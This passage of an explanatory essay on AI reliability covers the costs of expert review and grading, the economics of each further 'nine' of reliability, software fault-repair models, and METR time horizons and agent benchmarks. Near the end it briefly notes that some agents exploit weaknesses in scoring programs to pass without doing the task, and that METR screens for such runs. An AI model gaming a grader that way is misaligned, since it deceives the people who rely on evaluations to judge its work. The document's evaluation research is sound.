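Evidence about what graders miss is much weaker. In the 2026 study of Claude conversations, the small screening model discarded about 12% of those that a larger model would have rated moderate or severe. That figure leaves out any failure that both models miss. If the screening model also discarded 12% of the conversations with a severe risk of false beliefs, about 1 in 9,000 of the conversations it discarded would be severe. Experts would need about 860,000 reviews, or 72,000 hours and $7.2 million, to measure that rate to within 20%, even if privacy rules allowed them to read the conversations.

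A grader that catches nearly every failure may also flag too many harmless outputs to save experts many hours. If it rejected about a quarter of harmless text, as Ziegler and colleagues' story filter did, experts would still have to read about 735,000 of 3 million outputs, at a cost of $6.1 million before any audit.

### When uniform review is still worth paying for

The alternative is targeted sampling, in which experts spend more of their time on the outputs most likely to contain failures. This requires some idea of where the failures are, so uniform review is useful for a new model whose weaknesses nobody knows yet. If a tenth of a model's failures come from a cause its developer never thought of, about a tenth of the failures in a random sample will too.

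If the reviewers are accurate, uniform review also gives an unbiased estimate of the failure rate. On average, the share of failures in a random sample equals the share in all outputs, so the developer can calculate the estimate without weights or a model of the risk. This is why an audit of unflagged outputs should draw them at random. An audit of only the outputs with the highest risk scores from the grader might find more failures, but it would miss any that the grader scored as completely safe.

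One sample can cover many kinds of failure. If experts check 30,000 outputs for 20 kinds of failure and find none, the rule of three bounds the rate of all 20 combined at 1 in 10,000. Using a separate sample for each kind would take 20 times as many reviews to bound each one at that rate. The saving will be smaller if experts miss more failures of each kind when looking for all 20, as the luggage game suggests they might.

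For failure rates around 1 in 1,000, the whole test costs about $25,000, so a developer has little reason to look for a more efficient method. A small permanent programme in which experts read 100 random outputs a week takes about 430 hours and costs $43,000 a year. After a year without a failure, the upper bound on the failure rate is about 1 in 1,700, provided that the developer hasn't changed the model during that year.

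## What each further nine of reliability costs

Ruling out a failure rate ten times lower takes ten times as many reviews. Engineers call each tenfold cut in the failure rate a nine, after the digits of the success rate. A system that succeeds 99% of the time has two nines, one that succeeds 99.9% has three, and n nines means a failure rate of 10⁻ⁿ. For services that run all day, engineers often count downtime instead. According to Google's *Embracing Risk*, a chapter of its handbook on running reliable services, four nines allow 52.56 minutes of downtime a year. Littlewood (1996), in *Evaluation of Software Dependability*, mentions an American air traffic control system required to be down for less than three seconds a year, or about seven nines.

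Whether another nine is worth pursuing depends on how many failures it prevents and what it costs to engineer and verify. In a service with a million outputs, the third nine prevents 9,000 failures, the fourth 900 and the fifth 90. Each nine also takes ten times as many trials to verify as the one before. By the rule of three, showing those nines takes 3,000, 30,000 and 300,000 trials without a failure. The number of trials per prevented failure therefore rises a hundredfold with each nine, from about 0.33 for the third to 33 for the fourth and 3,300 for the fifth.

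A reliability target can be relaxed because it is too hard to verify. Sizewell B's computer-based protection system originally had to fail less than once in 10,000 demands. Littlewood reports that people doubted whether anyone could demonstrate this, so analysts re-examined the safety case for the whole reactor and found that once in 1,000 would be enough. Giving up that nine reduced the number of failure-free demands needed for 99% confidence from about 46,000 to about 4,600.

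### Constant work or a hundredfold rise

People who build reliable systems disagree about how much engineering work each further nine takes. Andrej Karpathy, who led Tesla's self-driving work from 2017 to 2022, told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in October 2025 that "every single nine is the same amount of work". A demo that works 90% of the time has the first nine. He thought Tesla had gone through two or three more nines in his five years there and still had more to go.

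He also described a perfect ride in an early Waymo around 2014, which made him think the technology was almost ready. After one trial without a failure, the 95% upper confidence bound on the failure rate is still 95%, so his later distrust of demos is statistically sound. His claim about work is harder to check because he wasn't sure how many nines Tesla had gained and gave no measure of the work. A team that grows or gets better tools can reach each nine in the same time even if the work increases.

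Patel suggested that AI might progress more easily in other fields, because much of the decade spent on driverless cars went into basic perception and common sense, which newer models already have to some extent. Karpathy only partly agreed, because he thought language models still had many gaps. Even if Patel is right, his argument applies mainly to the first few nines.

Google's handbook says that an improvement in reliability "may cost 100x more than the previous increment". The cost includes spare computers and the time of engineers who could have built new features. If the fourth nine costs $10 million, the fourth, fifth and sixth together cost $30 million at Karpathy's constant rate, or about $101 billion if each costs 100 times the one before. Google gives no data for the 100x figure and doesn't say that an increment is a whole nine.

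The cost of each further nine can stay constant for a while and then change abruptly. Spare computers, for example, should add nines cheaply at first. If each of two computers is down 1% of the time and they fail independently, both are down 0.01% of the time, so the second computer adds two nines. A third would add two more. But if a faulty configuration file also takes down all the computers 0.01% of the time, the third adds almost nothing, and the next nine requires preventing bad configurations, which probably costs more than adding a computer.

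In Google's example, a service earns $1 million and every request is worth the same. Going from 99.9% to 99.99% makes another 0.09% of requests succeed, which is worth $900. The next nine would be worth $90. Because the value falls tenfold each time, another nine eventually costs more than it is worth, even if Karpathy is right that each one takes the same amount of work. If the cost rises with each nine, this happens sooner.

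### Repairing the frequent faults first

In 1984, Edward Adams published data on faults that customers had reported in IBM software. Many would each appear only about once in 5,000 years of use. Ladkin (2005), in *Taking Software Seriously*, says that a third of the reports concerned faults at least this rare, while Littlewood (2005), in *Dependability Assessment of Software-based Systems*, puts such faults at more than 60%.

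Ladkin infers from his figure that testing can find the faults behind at most two-thirds of failures. That would be wrong if his one-third figure is a share of faults rather than failures, because faults that rarely strike cause few failures. Suppose a program has one fault that strikes once a year and 99 that each strike once in 5,000 years. The rare ones are 99% of the faults but cause 2% of the failures. Repairing the frequent fault removes the other 98%, and repairing dozens of the rare ones after that would have little visible effect.

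This is why a program with many faults can still be reliable. Littlewood estimates that Windows XP contained over a million faults, yet the average time between Windows failures had grown from 300 hours in the 1990s versions to about 3,000. That tenfold improvement equals one further nine of reliability, and it happened while Windows was getting larger and more complex.

In a paper from 1996, Bishop and Bloomfield, in *A Conservative Theory for Long Term Reliability Growth Prediction*, use the same idea to bound a program's future failure rate before anybody has watched it fail. Suppose a fault causes λ failures per hour on average, and programmers repair it as soon as it causes one. The chance that it is still there after t hours of use is e^(−λt), so on average it contributes

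λ × e^(−λt)

to the failure rate at that point. A frequent fault contributes little because somebody has probably repaired it by then, and a rare one contributes little because it seldom strikes. The worst case is a fault with λ = 1/t, which contributes 1/(e × t), where e is about 2.718. A program that started with N faults therefore has an expected failure rate of at most

N / (e × t).

Ladkin and Littlewood both consider one fault per 1,000 lines of code good work. At that rate, a program of 100,000 lines would have about 100 faults, and after 10,000 hours of use it should fail no more than once in 272 hours on average. The next nine, a failure rate ten times lower, takes 100,000 hours of use, and the one after that takes a million. In this example, the period of use is 37 times the average time between failures that can be claimed from it. This agrees with Littlewood's observation that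 testers typically need tens or hundreds of times as many hours as they want to claim.

The bound assumes that use doesn't change and that repairs work. If a fault has to cause five failures before programmers can diagnose it, the bound is five times higher. Bishop and Bloomfield compared the bound with records from several systems. A telephone exchange sometimes ran more than ten times longer between failures than the bound required. In Musa's data, two other systems occasionally failed more often than the bound allowed, perhaps because people had started to use the software in new ways.

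The bound is pessimistic because it gives every fault the worst possible frequency, while the frequencies of real faults vary much more. Bishop and Bloomfield (2003), in *Using a Log-normal Failure Rate Distribution for Worst Case Bound Reliability Prediction*, argue that the failure rates of faults should follow a log-normal distribution, meaning that their logarithms follow a bell curve. A fault deep in a program causes a failure only after the program has taken a particular series of branches, so its failure rate is a product of many probabilities, and products of many independent factors tend towards a log-normal distribution. They cite Mullen, who found that this distribution fitted Adams's data better than Adams's own model did.

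For five IBM products, the spread of the curve (its standard deviation in natural logarithms) was between 2.6 and 3.5. The table assumes a spread of 3 and a program with 1,000 faults, which programmers repair perfectly and in order of frequency. The last column shows how long the rarest fault in each row takes to appear on average, with the first row set to 1.

| Failure rate after the repairs | Further repairs needed | Relative use before the rarest appears |
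|---|---|---|
| 1/10 of the original | 43 | 1 |
| 1/100 | 207 | 23 |
| 1/1,000 | 286 | 230 |
| 1/10,000 | 228 | 1,500 |
| 1/100,000 | 133 | 7,700 |

The number of repairs per nine rises and then falls, varying by no more than a factor of seven, while the amount of use needed to find the faults grows several thousandfold. Karpathy could therefore be right about the work of repairing faults, and Littlewood right that testing times become "astronomically large". A company with millions of users accumulates those hours of use quickly, but its users experience the failures.

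Nagel and Skrivan's experiment, described in *Software reliability*, came even closer to requiring the same amount of work for each nine. In the program that Butler and Finelli used for their flight-software calculation, each nine took about 1.6 repairs. The table also leaves out the new faults that repairs can introduce.

### More training data

Developers can't repair a machine-learning model one line at a time, so they often train it on more data. The average error tends to fall as a power of the amount of data. If D is the number of training examples and the exponent is 0.3, then

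failure rate ∝ D^(−0.3).

If the failure rate falls as a power law in the amount of data, with an exponent of 0.3, each further nine of reliability (a tenfold cut in the failure rate) takes 10^(1/0.3), or about 2,150, times as much data. Two further nines take 4.6 million times as much. These figures are very sensitive to the exponent. With an exponent of 0.5, each nine takes 100 times as much data, and with 0.2 it takes 100,000 times as much.

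A simple model shows where such a law could come from. Suppose an AI mishandles each kind of situation until it has seen one example of it. A kind that makes up a share λ of use has a probability of about e^(−λD) of not appearing in D random examples, so it adds about λ × e^(−λD) to the failure rate. This is Bishop and Bloomfield's expression with examples in place of hours.

If there are five times as many kinds of situation for each tenfold drop in frequency, each rarer group makes up half as much of total use as the group before it. Ten times as much data then covers roughly one more group and halves the failure rate, which is what an exponent of 0.3 implies. If every group had the same number of kinds, ten times as much data would cut the failure rate tenfold. The data needed for each further nine therefore depends on how many kinds of rare situation there are, and driving and open-ended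 conversation probably have a great many.

The law may not hold for rare failures, because it describes average error, which depends mostly on ordinary inputs. A grader's false alarms can also hide further nines of reliability.

Developers can also choose their training data. OpenAI estimated that its 2025 update to GPT-5 cut poor responses to users in distress by 65% to 80%, which is about half to seven-tenths of a nine. With random data and an exponent of 0.3, the same reduction would have taken 33 to 210 times as much data. OpenAI doesn't report how much it added, but an increase that large seems unlikely for one update. Training on examples of a known problem is probably much more efficient than adding random data.

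Training a model on examples of its failures doesn't always work. Ziegler and colleagues trained their story filter on text that had fooled it, and the filter missed as many injuries in random stories as before. Someone also has to know about a problem before they can collect examples of it, and each further nine requires fixing rarer problems that fewer people have seen.

### When to stop

Suppose an AI service produces 100 million outputs a year, each failure costs $1,000, and each additional nine of reliability costs $10 million to engineer. The fourth nine reduces failures from 100,000 a year to 10,000 and saves $90 million a year, so it pays for itself in about six weeks. The fifth saves only $9 million a year, so a developer that replaces the model after a year should stop at four nines.

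In general, let p be the present failure rate, V the number of outputs a year, L the loss per failure, T the number of years the improvement lasts and C the cost of the next nine. A nine removes nine-tenths of the failures, so it is worth buying if

0.9 × p × V × L × T > C.

For the service above, with T = 1, this holds as long as the present failure rate is above about 1.1 in 10,000. The fifth nine falls just short, saving $9 million in a year at a cost of $10 million, but it would be worth buying if the improvement lasted slightly longer. Over three years, it would save $27 million. The sixth nine saves $900,000 a year and would take 11 years to pay back.

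The payback time depends more on how fast costs rise with each nine than on small errors in the other figures. The fifth nine pays for itself in 13 months if it costs the same as the fourth, in 11 years if it costs ten times as much, and in 111 years if it costs 100 times as much.

The developer may also want to verify each nine before release. If an expert paid $100 an hour spends three minutes on each review, a review costs $5, and a zero-failure test at 95% confidence costs $15/p, where p is now the failure rate to be ruled out.

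| Nine | Failures a year afterwards | Saved a year | Engineering | Zero-failure test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Third | 100,000 | $900 million | $10 million | $15,000 |
| Fourth | 10,000 | $90 million | $10 million | $150,000 |
| Fifth | 1,000 | $9 million | $10 million | $1.5 million |
| Sixth | 100 | $900,000 | $10 million | $15 million |
| Seventh | 10 | $90,000 | $10 million | $150 million |

Verification costs more than engineering once the failure rate falls below about 1 in 670,000, which is between the fifth nine and the sixth. If the developer needs to estimate the failure rate, p, to within 20%, the test must produce about 96 failures and costs $480/p, or $48 million at five nines. Verification then becomes the larger cost at a failure rate of about 1 in 21,000, before the fifth nine.

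The improvement saves money whether or not anyone verifies it, so a test is worth its price only if the result could change what the developer does. When customers notice and report failures, the developer can judge reliability from those reports. The service would have about 27 failures a day at four nines and about three at five nines, so the developer would see the difference within days. Paying for a large test before release makes more sense when nobody would report the failures, or when even a few would be unacceptable.

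The rule also uses one average loss for all outputs. Google avoids this in its storage systems by running separate groups of computers for different needs. Groups built for bulk processing can cost as little as 10% to 50% of the price of those built for fast, reliable responses. An AI developer could also treat its riskiest outputs separately.

Suppose that 1% of the service's outputs account for 90% of its losses, and that the service has reached four nines. Failures among those million outputs would cost $9 million a year. Having experts read every one before release would cost $5 million. If the experts caught 70% of the failures, as radiologists did with cancers in normal screening work, they would prevent $6.3 million in losses a year. Reviewing these outputs would then be worthwhile, even though achieving a fifth nine for the whole service is not.

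### Catastrophes and losses that do not add up

Karpathy told Patel that the harm from a software failure is "almost unbounded". A small chance of a catastrophe can account for most of the average loss. Suppose 1 failure in 100,000 causes a $10 billion disaster, and the rest still cost $1,000 each. The average loss per failure rises to about $101,000, and the fifth nine is worth $909 million a year instead of $9 million.

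The developer would probably not discover this from its records. At four nines, the service has 10,000 failures and about a 10% chance of the disaster each year. By the rule of three, the developer would need 300,000 failures without a disaster, or 30 years of operation, to show that fewer than 1 failure in 100,000 is disastrous. Until the disaster happens, the records will show an average cost of $1,000 per failure, which supports stopping at four nines.

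A company also can't lose more than it has. If the developer is worth $1 billion, it bears $1 billion of the disaster's $10 billion cost and other people bear the rest. The fifth nine is therefore worth only $99 million a year to the company, about a ninth of its value to everyone. The company would still buy this nine for $10 million, but not for $200 million, even though it would be worth that price to everyone combined.

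When a failure could kill many people or do permanent damage, averaging it with ordinary losses may be the wrong approach. A regulator could instead decide what chance of any such failure is acceptable and derive the failure rate from that. If the system produces a billion outputs over ten years, allowing a 1% chance of failure in that time means a rate of at most 1 in 100 billion, or eleven nines of reliability. The zero-failure test for that rate would cost $1.5 trillion at $5 per review.

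Limiting the damage a failure can do may be more practical than adding another nine. In the stopping rule, cutting the loss per failure tenfold reduces expected losses just as much. A bank that lets an AI system make payments could cap each one at $1,000 and check the cap with ordinary software. It would also have to cap the total, because a million wrong payments could lose $1 billion.

The rule also assumes that 10,000 failures cost 10,000 times as much as one. Google points out that a low, constant rate of errors and an occasional complete outage can produce the same number of failed requests but affect a business very differently. Ten thousand wrong invoices spread over a year might cost $1,000 each to fix. If they all went out in one afternoon, the company could lose its largest customer, or it could spend very little if one correction fixed them all.

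An extra nine matters less to users whose internet connection fails more often than the service does. Google has measured typical error rates of 0.01% to 1% for internet providers. For a user whose connection fails 0.1% of the time, a service with four nines raises the total failure rate to 0.11%, and one with five nines raises it to 0.101%. Going from four nines to five therefore removes 90% of the service's failures but only about 8% of the failures the user sees.

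Some steps matter more than others because later work depends on them. If an AI agent makes one serious mistake early in a long task, everything it does afterwards may be worthless, so the loss from that step can equal the value of the whole task.

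## How AI agents perform when near-perfect success is required

If an AI agent has to complete 20 steps, gets each one right 99% of the time, and fails the task if it gets any step wrong, it succeeds with probability 0.99²⁰, or 82%. The table gives the success rate for longer tasks and more reliable steps.

| Steps in the task | 99% per step | 99.9% per step | 99.99% per step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 82% | 98% | 99.8% |
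| 100 | 37% | 90% | 99% |
| 1,000 | 0.004% | 37% | 90% |

To complete 99% of 20-step tasks, an agent can fail on only about 1 step in 2,000, assuming that failures are independent and that it never repairs them. If it notices and repairs nine mistakes out of ten, a 1% failure rate per step falls to 0.1%, and its success rate on 20-step tasks rises from 82% to 98%. Making one-tenth as many mistakes would raise the success rate by the same amount.

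### METR's time horizons

Researchers can rarely count the steps in a real task, so METR measures a task's length by how long a skilled person takes to do it. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the tasks come mainly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and each agent attempts every task six times. METR then fits a curve that relates the agent's success rate to the time a person needs. The 50% time horizon is the task length at which the curve predicts a 50% success rate, and the 80% horizon is the length at which it predicts 80%. The agent usually works several times faster than the person.

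The horizon shrinks quickly as the required success rate rises. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best model in METR's original tests, had a 50% horizon of 59 minutes and an 80% horizon of 15 minutes. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) found that 80% horizons were generally four to six times shorter than 50% horizons, and had too little data to measure a 95% horizon.

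The 50% horizon has grown much longer since then. AXRP's *47* (2026), a podcast interview with METR's David Rein, gives 4 hours 50 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5. Lee (2026) reports in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* that METR estimated 12 hours for its successor, Claude Opus 4.6, with a confidence interval of 5 to 66 hours. In May 2026 METR added Claude Mythos Preview, with a horizon of at least 16 hours, and warned that it could not reliably measure longer horizons with its tasks.

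Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) published an update to METR's tests in November, in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. The update adds much longer and more open-ended tasks, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Longer tasks help to measure a strong agent's 50% horizon, but not its 99% horizon, which requires many short tasks.

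METR does not publish a 99% time horizon, partly because very short tasks are hard to design and hard to time people on, and a few broken tasks could change the result. Anyone who wants a 99% figure therefore has to extrapolate. In *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, Marcus, a long-standing critic of language models, objects that a 50% threshold does not address reliability at all.

### A constant chance of failure per minute

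Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed the simplest way to do this. Suppose an agent has the same chance of failing in every minute of human work, however far it has got. Engineers call the chance of failing in the next moment, given success so far, the hazard rate. With a constant hazard rate λ, the chance of completing a task of t minutes is

e^(−λt).

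This is the formula for radioactive decay, and the 50% horizon, T₅₀, is the agent's half-life. The success rate can therefore also be written as 0.5^(t/T₅₀). Setting this equal to a required success rate p and solving for t gives the horizon at that rate:

T_p = T₅₀ × ln p / ln 0.5.

For a 50% horizon of 16 hours, the 80% horizon is 5 hours 9 minutes, the 99% horizon is 14 minutes and the 99.9% horizon is 1.4 minutes. When p is close to 1, ln p is close to −(1 − p), so the horizon is roughly proportional to the failure rate the user will accept. Each additional nine of reliability, such as going from 99% to 99.9%, makes the longest acceptable task about ten times shorter.

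If time horizons double every four months, each additional nine of reliability takes about 13 months, the time horizons need to grow tenfold. At that rate, if an agent now completes 16-hour tasks half the time, its successors would reach 99% success on those tasks in about two years and 99.9% in a little over three. Ord used the seven-month doubling time that METR had measured for the period since 2019, which makes each nine take about two years.

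Ord thought the model fitted METR's results about as well as METR's own curve, with one adjustable number instead of two. The model could also explain why agents succeed less often at longer tasks. If a task is a chain of smaller tasks and failing any of them fails the whole task, doubling its length squares the success rate. An agent with a 50% chance of completing a task would then have a 25% chance of completing one twice as long. A good fit would suggest that agents are poor at recovering from their own mistakes.

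People succeeded at long tasks more often than the model predicts. Their success rate was about 50% for tasks of an hour and a half and still above 20% at 12 hours. Twelve hours is eight half-lives, so the model predicts 0.4%. Ord's paper gives 6% because it halves the rate each time the task length doubles instead of squaring it. People may be better at correcting errors, but the graph also combines people of different ability, which by itself would make the curve fall more slowly.

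### Why the measured 80% horizons are shorter

The constant-hazard model predicts that an agent's 80% horizon will be 32% of its 50% horizon. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, this gives an 80% horizon of 19 minutes, and METR measured 15. That gap is within the margin of error, but most later AI models also have shorter 80% horizons than predicted. In *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, Ruiqi Zhao (2026) refitted METR's curve to METR's newer set of tasks and found that the 80% horizon was 25% or less of the 50% horizon for nine of the ten leading AI models.

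Hamilton (2026) tried the next simplest model, the Weibull curve, which adds a number κ that lets the hazard rate change:

success rate = 0.5^((t/T₅₀)^κ).

With κ = 1, this is Ord's constant-hazard model. With κ below 1, the hazard rate falls as the task goes on, so the agent does better than Ord's model on tasks longer than its 50% horizon and worse on shorter ones. Hamilton found values of κ between 0.6 and 0.9 for the best AI models and about 0.37 for people. Ord accepted this result, writing in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* that agents probably don't have a constant hazard rate.

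The table applies both ends of Hamilton's range to an agent with a 50% horizon of 16 hours.

| Success rate required | Constant hazard (κ = 1) | κ = 0.9 | κ = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 5 h 9 min | 4 h 32 min | 2 h 25 min |
| 90% | 2 h 26 min | 1 h 58 min | 42 min |
| 99% | 14 min | 9 min | 50 seconds |
| 99.9% | 83 seconds | 40 seconds | 1 second |

The horizons in the three columns all start from the same 50% horizon, but they differ by a factor of about two at 80% success and nearly 80 at 99.9%. With κ = 0.6, each additional nine of reliability makes the longest acceptable task 46 times shorter and takes 22 months of progress to offset, compared with ten times and 13 months when κ = 1.

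Even the 80% horizons are uncertain, because METR reads them off the same fitted curve as the 50% horizons and they depend on the shape it chose for that curve. Moss (2026), in *METR’s data can’t distinguish between trajectories*, allowed tasks of the same length to differ in difficulty, and this changed the 80% horizons by about a factor of ten. Uncertainty in the 50% horizon also carries over to the 99% horizon, which the constant-hazard formula puts anywhere between 4 and 57 minutes for Claude Opus 4.6.

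There is also direct evidence against extending any smooth curve to very short tasks. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Nguyen and Fithian (2026) used 228 tasks and 26 AI models to estimate how a task's difficulty for an AI rises with the time it takes a human. Difficulty hardly rises between 2 and 30 minutes. For an agent with a 16-hour horizon, the constant-hazard model predicts a failure rate of 2.1% on 30-minute tasks and 0.14% on 2-minute ones. If both are about equally hard for the agent, giving it shorter tasks within that range will reduce its failure rate by much less than a factor of ten.

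Results may be very different for tasks outside METR's set. In a January note on the limits of its method, METR (2026) reported that time horizons were 40 to 100 times shorter for operating a computer by looking at its screen. If that gap still applied, an agent with a 16-hour software horizon would have a 50% horizon of 10 to 24 minutes for such work, and a 99% horizon of 8 to 21 seconds under Ord's model. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues that the 80% horizon on real work inside OpenAI grew much more slowly between June and October than extrapolations of METR's chart predicted. This is one commentator's reading of company data, but it is a reason not to apply the four-month doubling time to every kind of work.

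### Tasks that an agent always or never completes

The hazard rate can fall over time because tasks differ in difficulty, even if agents do not become more dependable as they work on a task. Suppose that an agent has a half-life of one hour on half of all tasks and 100 hours on the other half, with a constant hazard rate within each group. Across all tasks, 25% of attempts fail in the first hour, 17% of the remaining attempts fail in the second, and 11% of those still remaining fail in the third, because a growing share of the remaining attempts are on the easier tasks.

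Ord had mentioned this possibility in a 2025 footnote. Zhao shows mathematically that a falling curve like Hamilton's is consistent with both explanations, however much data it is based on, and even with a hazard rate that rises within each task.

Running the same task twice helps show whether the hazard rate changes during a task. If the rate is constant, succeeding twice at a one-hour task is as hard as succeeding once at a similar two-hour task. The equivalent single task is shorter than two hours if the rate rises during the task, and longer if it falls. Zhao found that, for the median of 20 models, two successes were as hard as one success at a task about 1.6 times as long. The main analyses showed no clear sign of a falling rate for any model, and nine of the ten leading models showed a rising one.

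The result for those nine disappears when the analysis includes only tasks that METR timed people doing, and leaves out those whose times it estimated. Zhao also assumes that repeated runs are independent and that a long task behaves like a short one continued for longer, and could not check either assumption. The paper is a single-author preprint, and Zhao says AI assistants did much of the mathematics and wrote the code. The argument that the curve alone can't settle the matter is much stronger than the evidence for a rising rate.

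METR reports that GPT-5, whose 50% horizon was about 2 hours 17 minutes, succeeded every time on about a third of the tasks between 90 minutes and 3 hours long, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. A user who could tell in advance which tasks belonged to the first group might get far better than 50% reliability by choosing only those. The pattern makes little difference to a user who gives the agent a varied mix of tasks, because the average success rate is the same whether failures are concentrated in certain tasks or spread evenly across them.

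However, six successes in six runs are weak evidence that a task belongs to that group, because the 95% upper confidence bound on the failure rate is still 39%.

Retrying also has limited benefit. Suppose the agent succeeds half the time on each task in the mixed group, and a perfect checker recognises correct results. The agent would complete 50% of all tasks with one attempt at each, 65% with up to four attempts, and 67% with unlimited attempts, because it never completes the last third. To get near-perfect success, the user would have to keep those tasks away from the agent or improve the agent.

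### Reliability measured separately from accuracy

*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) examines whether agents became more reliable as they became more capable. The researchers, at Princeton University, tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between early 2024 and mid-2026, on two benchmarks (standard sets of test tasks). GAIA has 165 tasks that involve searching the web, handling files and reasoning in several steps. In τ-bench, the agent handles customer service, such as changing bookings and issuing refunds, and the researchers used 26 of its airline tasks.

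They ran each task five times. They also reworded the instructions, changed the format of the data and made tools fail a fifth of the time. After each task the agent rated its own confidence, and a language model looked for broken rules, such as an unauthorised change to a booking. From these results the researchers calculated twelve measures in four groups:

| Group | What the measures compare |
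|---|---|
| Consistency | Results, types of action, order of actions, and cost across repeated runs |
| Robustness | Success with and without tool failures, format changes and rewording |
| Predictability | The agent's stated confidence and its actual success (three measures) |
| Safety | How often the agent breaks rules, and how serious the violations are |

Over 24 months of model releases, the overall reliability score rose slightly while accuracy rose much more. The reliability score improved moderately on τ-bench and barely on GAIA. Agents that could complete a task often failed when they repeated it, and smaller models were frequently at least as consistent as larger ones. Newer models did give more realistic estimates of their confidence and break fewer rules. They handled tool failures well, but many still did worse when the request was reworded.

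Rabanser and colleagues designed the score to be independent of accuracy, so it can't show whether agents fail in use almost as often as they did two years ago. If an agent completes a share p of the runs of a task, its consistency on that task is (2p − 1)², which is 1 for an agent that always succeeds and also for one that always fails. If an agent goes from always failing to succeeding nine times in ten, its consistency falls from 1 to 0.64. The robustness scores are ratios, so a drop in accuracy from 90% to 81% when tools fail counts the same as a drop from 50% to 45%.

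Consistency of results also makes up only a ninth of the overall score. Another two ninths depend on whether the agent takes similar actions and uses similar resources each time. Those may matter to an auditor, but not to a customer who gets the right refund by a different route. Rabanser and colleagues left safety out of the total so that good averages elsewhere wouldn't hide a rare disaster.

The study is good evidence that capability and consistency can improve at different speeds and that a single accuracy figure doesn't show the difference, but it is weak evidence about how many nines of reliability any agent has. The researchers tried only one set of supporting software for each benchmark. They also turned off random word choice where models allowed it, which they say may make agents look more reliable than they are in ordinary use. They add that an agent that succeeds 90% of the time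 and fails unpredictably can be a useful assistant if a person checks its work, but may be unacceptable if it works alone.

### Too few tasks to show a high success rate

The table uses the zero-failure formula to show what failure rate an agent's success on every run of a benchmark would rule out at 95% confidence. The last column counts all the runs of a task as one trial, which is appropriate if they always succeed or fail together.

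| Benchmark | Tasks | Runs per task | Bound if all runs are independent | Bound if runs of a task always agree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| τ-bench, corrected airline tasks | 26 | 5 | 2.3% | 11% |
| GAIA | 165 | 5 | 0.36% | 1.8% |
| METR's Time Horizon 1.1 | 228 | 6 | 0.22% | 1.3% |

The true value will usually lie between those in the last two columns. For GPT-5, it would be closer to the last column, because the model gave the same result every time on two-thirds of the tasks near its horizon. If so, a perfect score on any of these benchmarks would not establish even 99% success. The smallest benchmark has too few runs to reliably distinguish success rates such as 99% and 99.9%. An agent that fails on 1% of runs has a 27% chance of completing all 130 runs in the τ-bench test, even if the runs are independent.

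METR's tasks also range in length from seconds to many hours, so any one length has far fewer tasks than the full set. *How to game the METR plot* counts only 14 tasks between one and four hours in the older set. Completing all 14 would put an upper bound of 19% on a model's failure rate, and completing one or two more of them can noticeably lengthen its estimated horizon. When METR (2026) introduced the newer set in January, it acknowledged that the set had relatively few tasks that the latest models could not do.

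### Wrong answer keys

Benchmarks also contain mistakes, such as answer keys that reject correct work. These keys hide improvements just as a grader's false alarms do. If 1% of tasks have such a key, cutting an agent's true failure rate from 0.1% to 0.01% lowers the measured rate only from 1.1% to 1.01%.

Actual error rates in benchmark tasks can be much higher. Rabanser and colleagues used only 26 airline tasks because a 2025 audit by Cuadron and colleagues had found errors in 24 of the original 50. Some had wrong answer keys and others had ambiguous instructions. If all of these errors caused correct work to fail, a perfect agent would score 52%. Rabanser and colleagues found that accuracy was significantly higher on the 26 tasks than on all 50. Most agents' confidence also matched their accuracy better, because on the full set they had been marked overconfident when they were right and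 the answer key was wrong.

Removing bad tasks makes the test fairer, but having fewer tasks reduces the reliability it can demonstrate. If repeated runs always agree, a run with no failures puts an upper bound on the failure rate of 5.8% with 50 tasks and 11% with 26.

Reviewers who reread only a highly reliable agent's few failures will find answer keys that reject correct work but miss those that accept incorrect work. Some agents also exploit weaknesses in the scoring program to pass without doing the task. METR searches for such runs with language models, keywords and manual checks, and has several people review the runs it flags. Correcting tasks only after an agent has failed them would overstate its success rate, so a fair audit has to include the tasks it passed.

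By the rule of three, an agent would have to complete about 300 different one-hour tasks without a failure to show 99% success at that length, and about 3,000 to show 99.9%. Timing one skilled person on each of the 3,000 tasks would take 3,000 hours, even if everyone succeeded on the first attempt. Fewer than about 1 in 10,000 of the answer keys could be wrong if these errors were to add less than a tenth to the measured failure rate.
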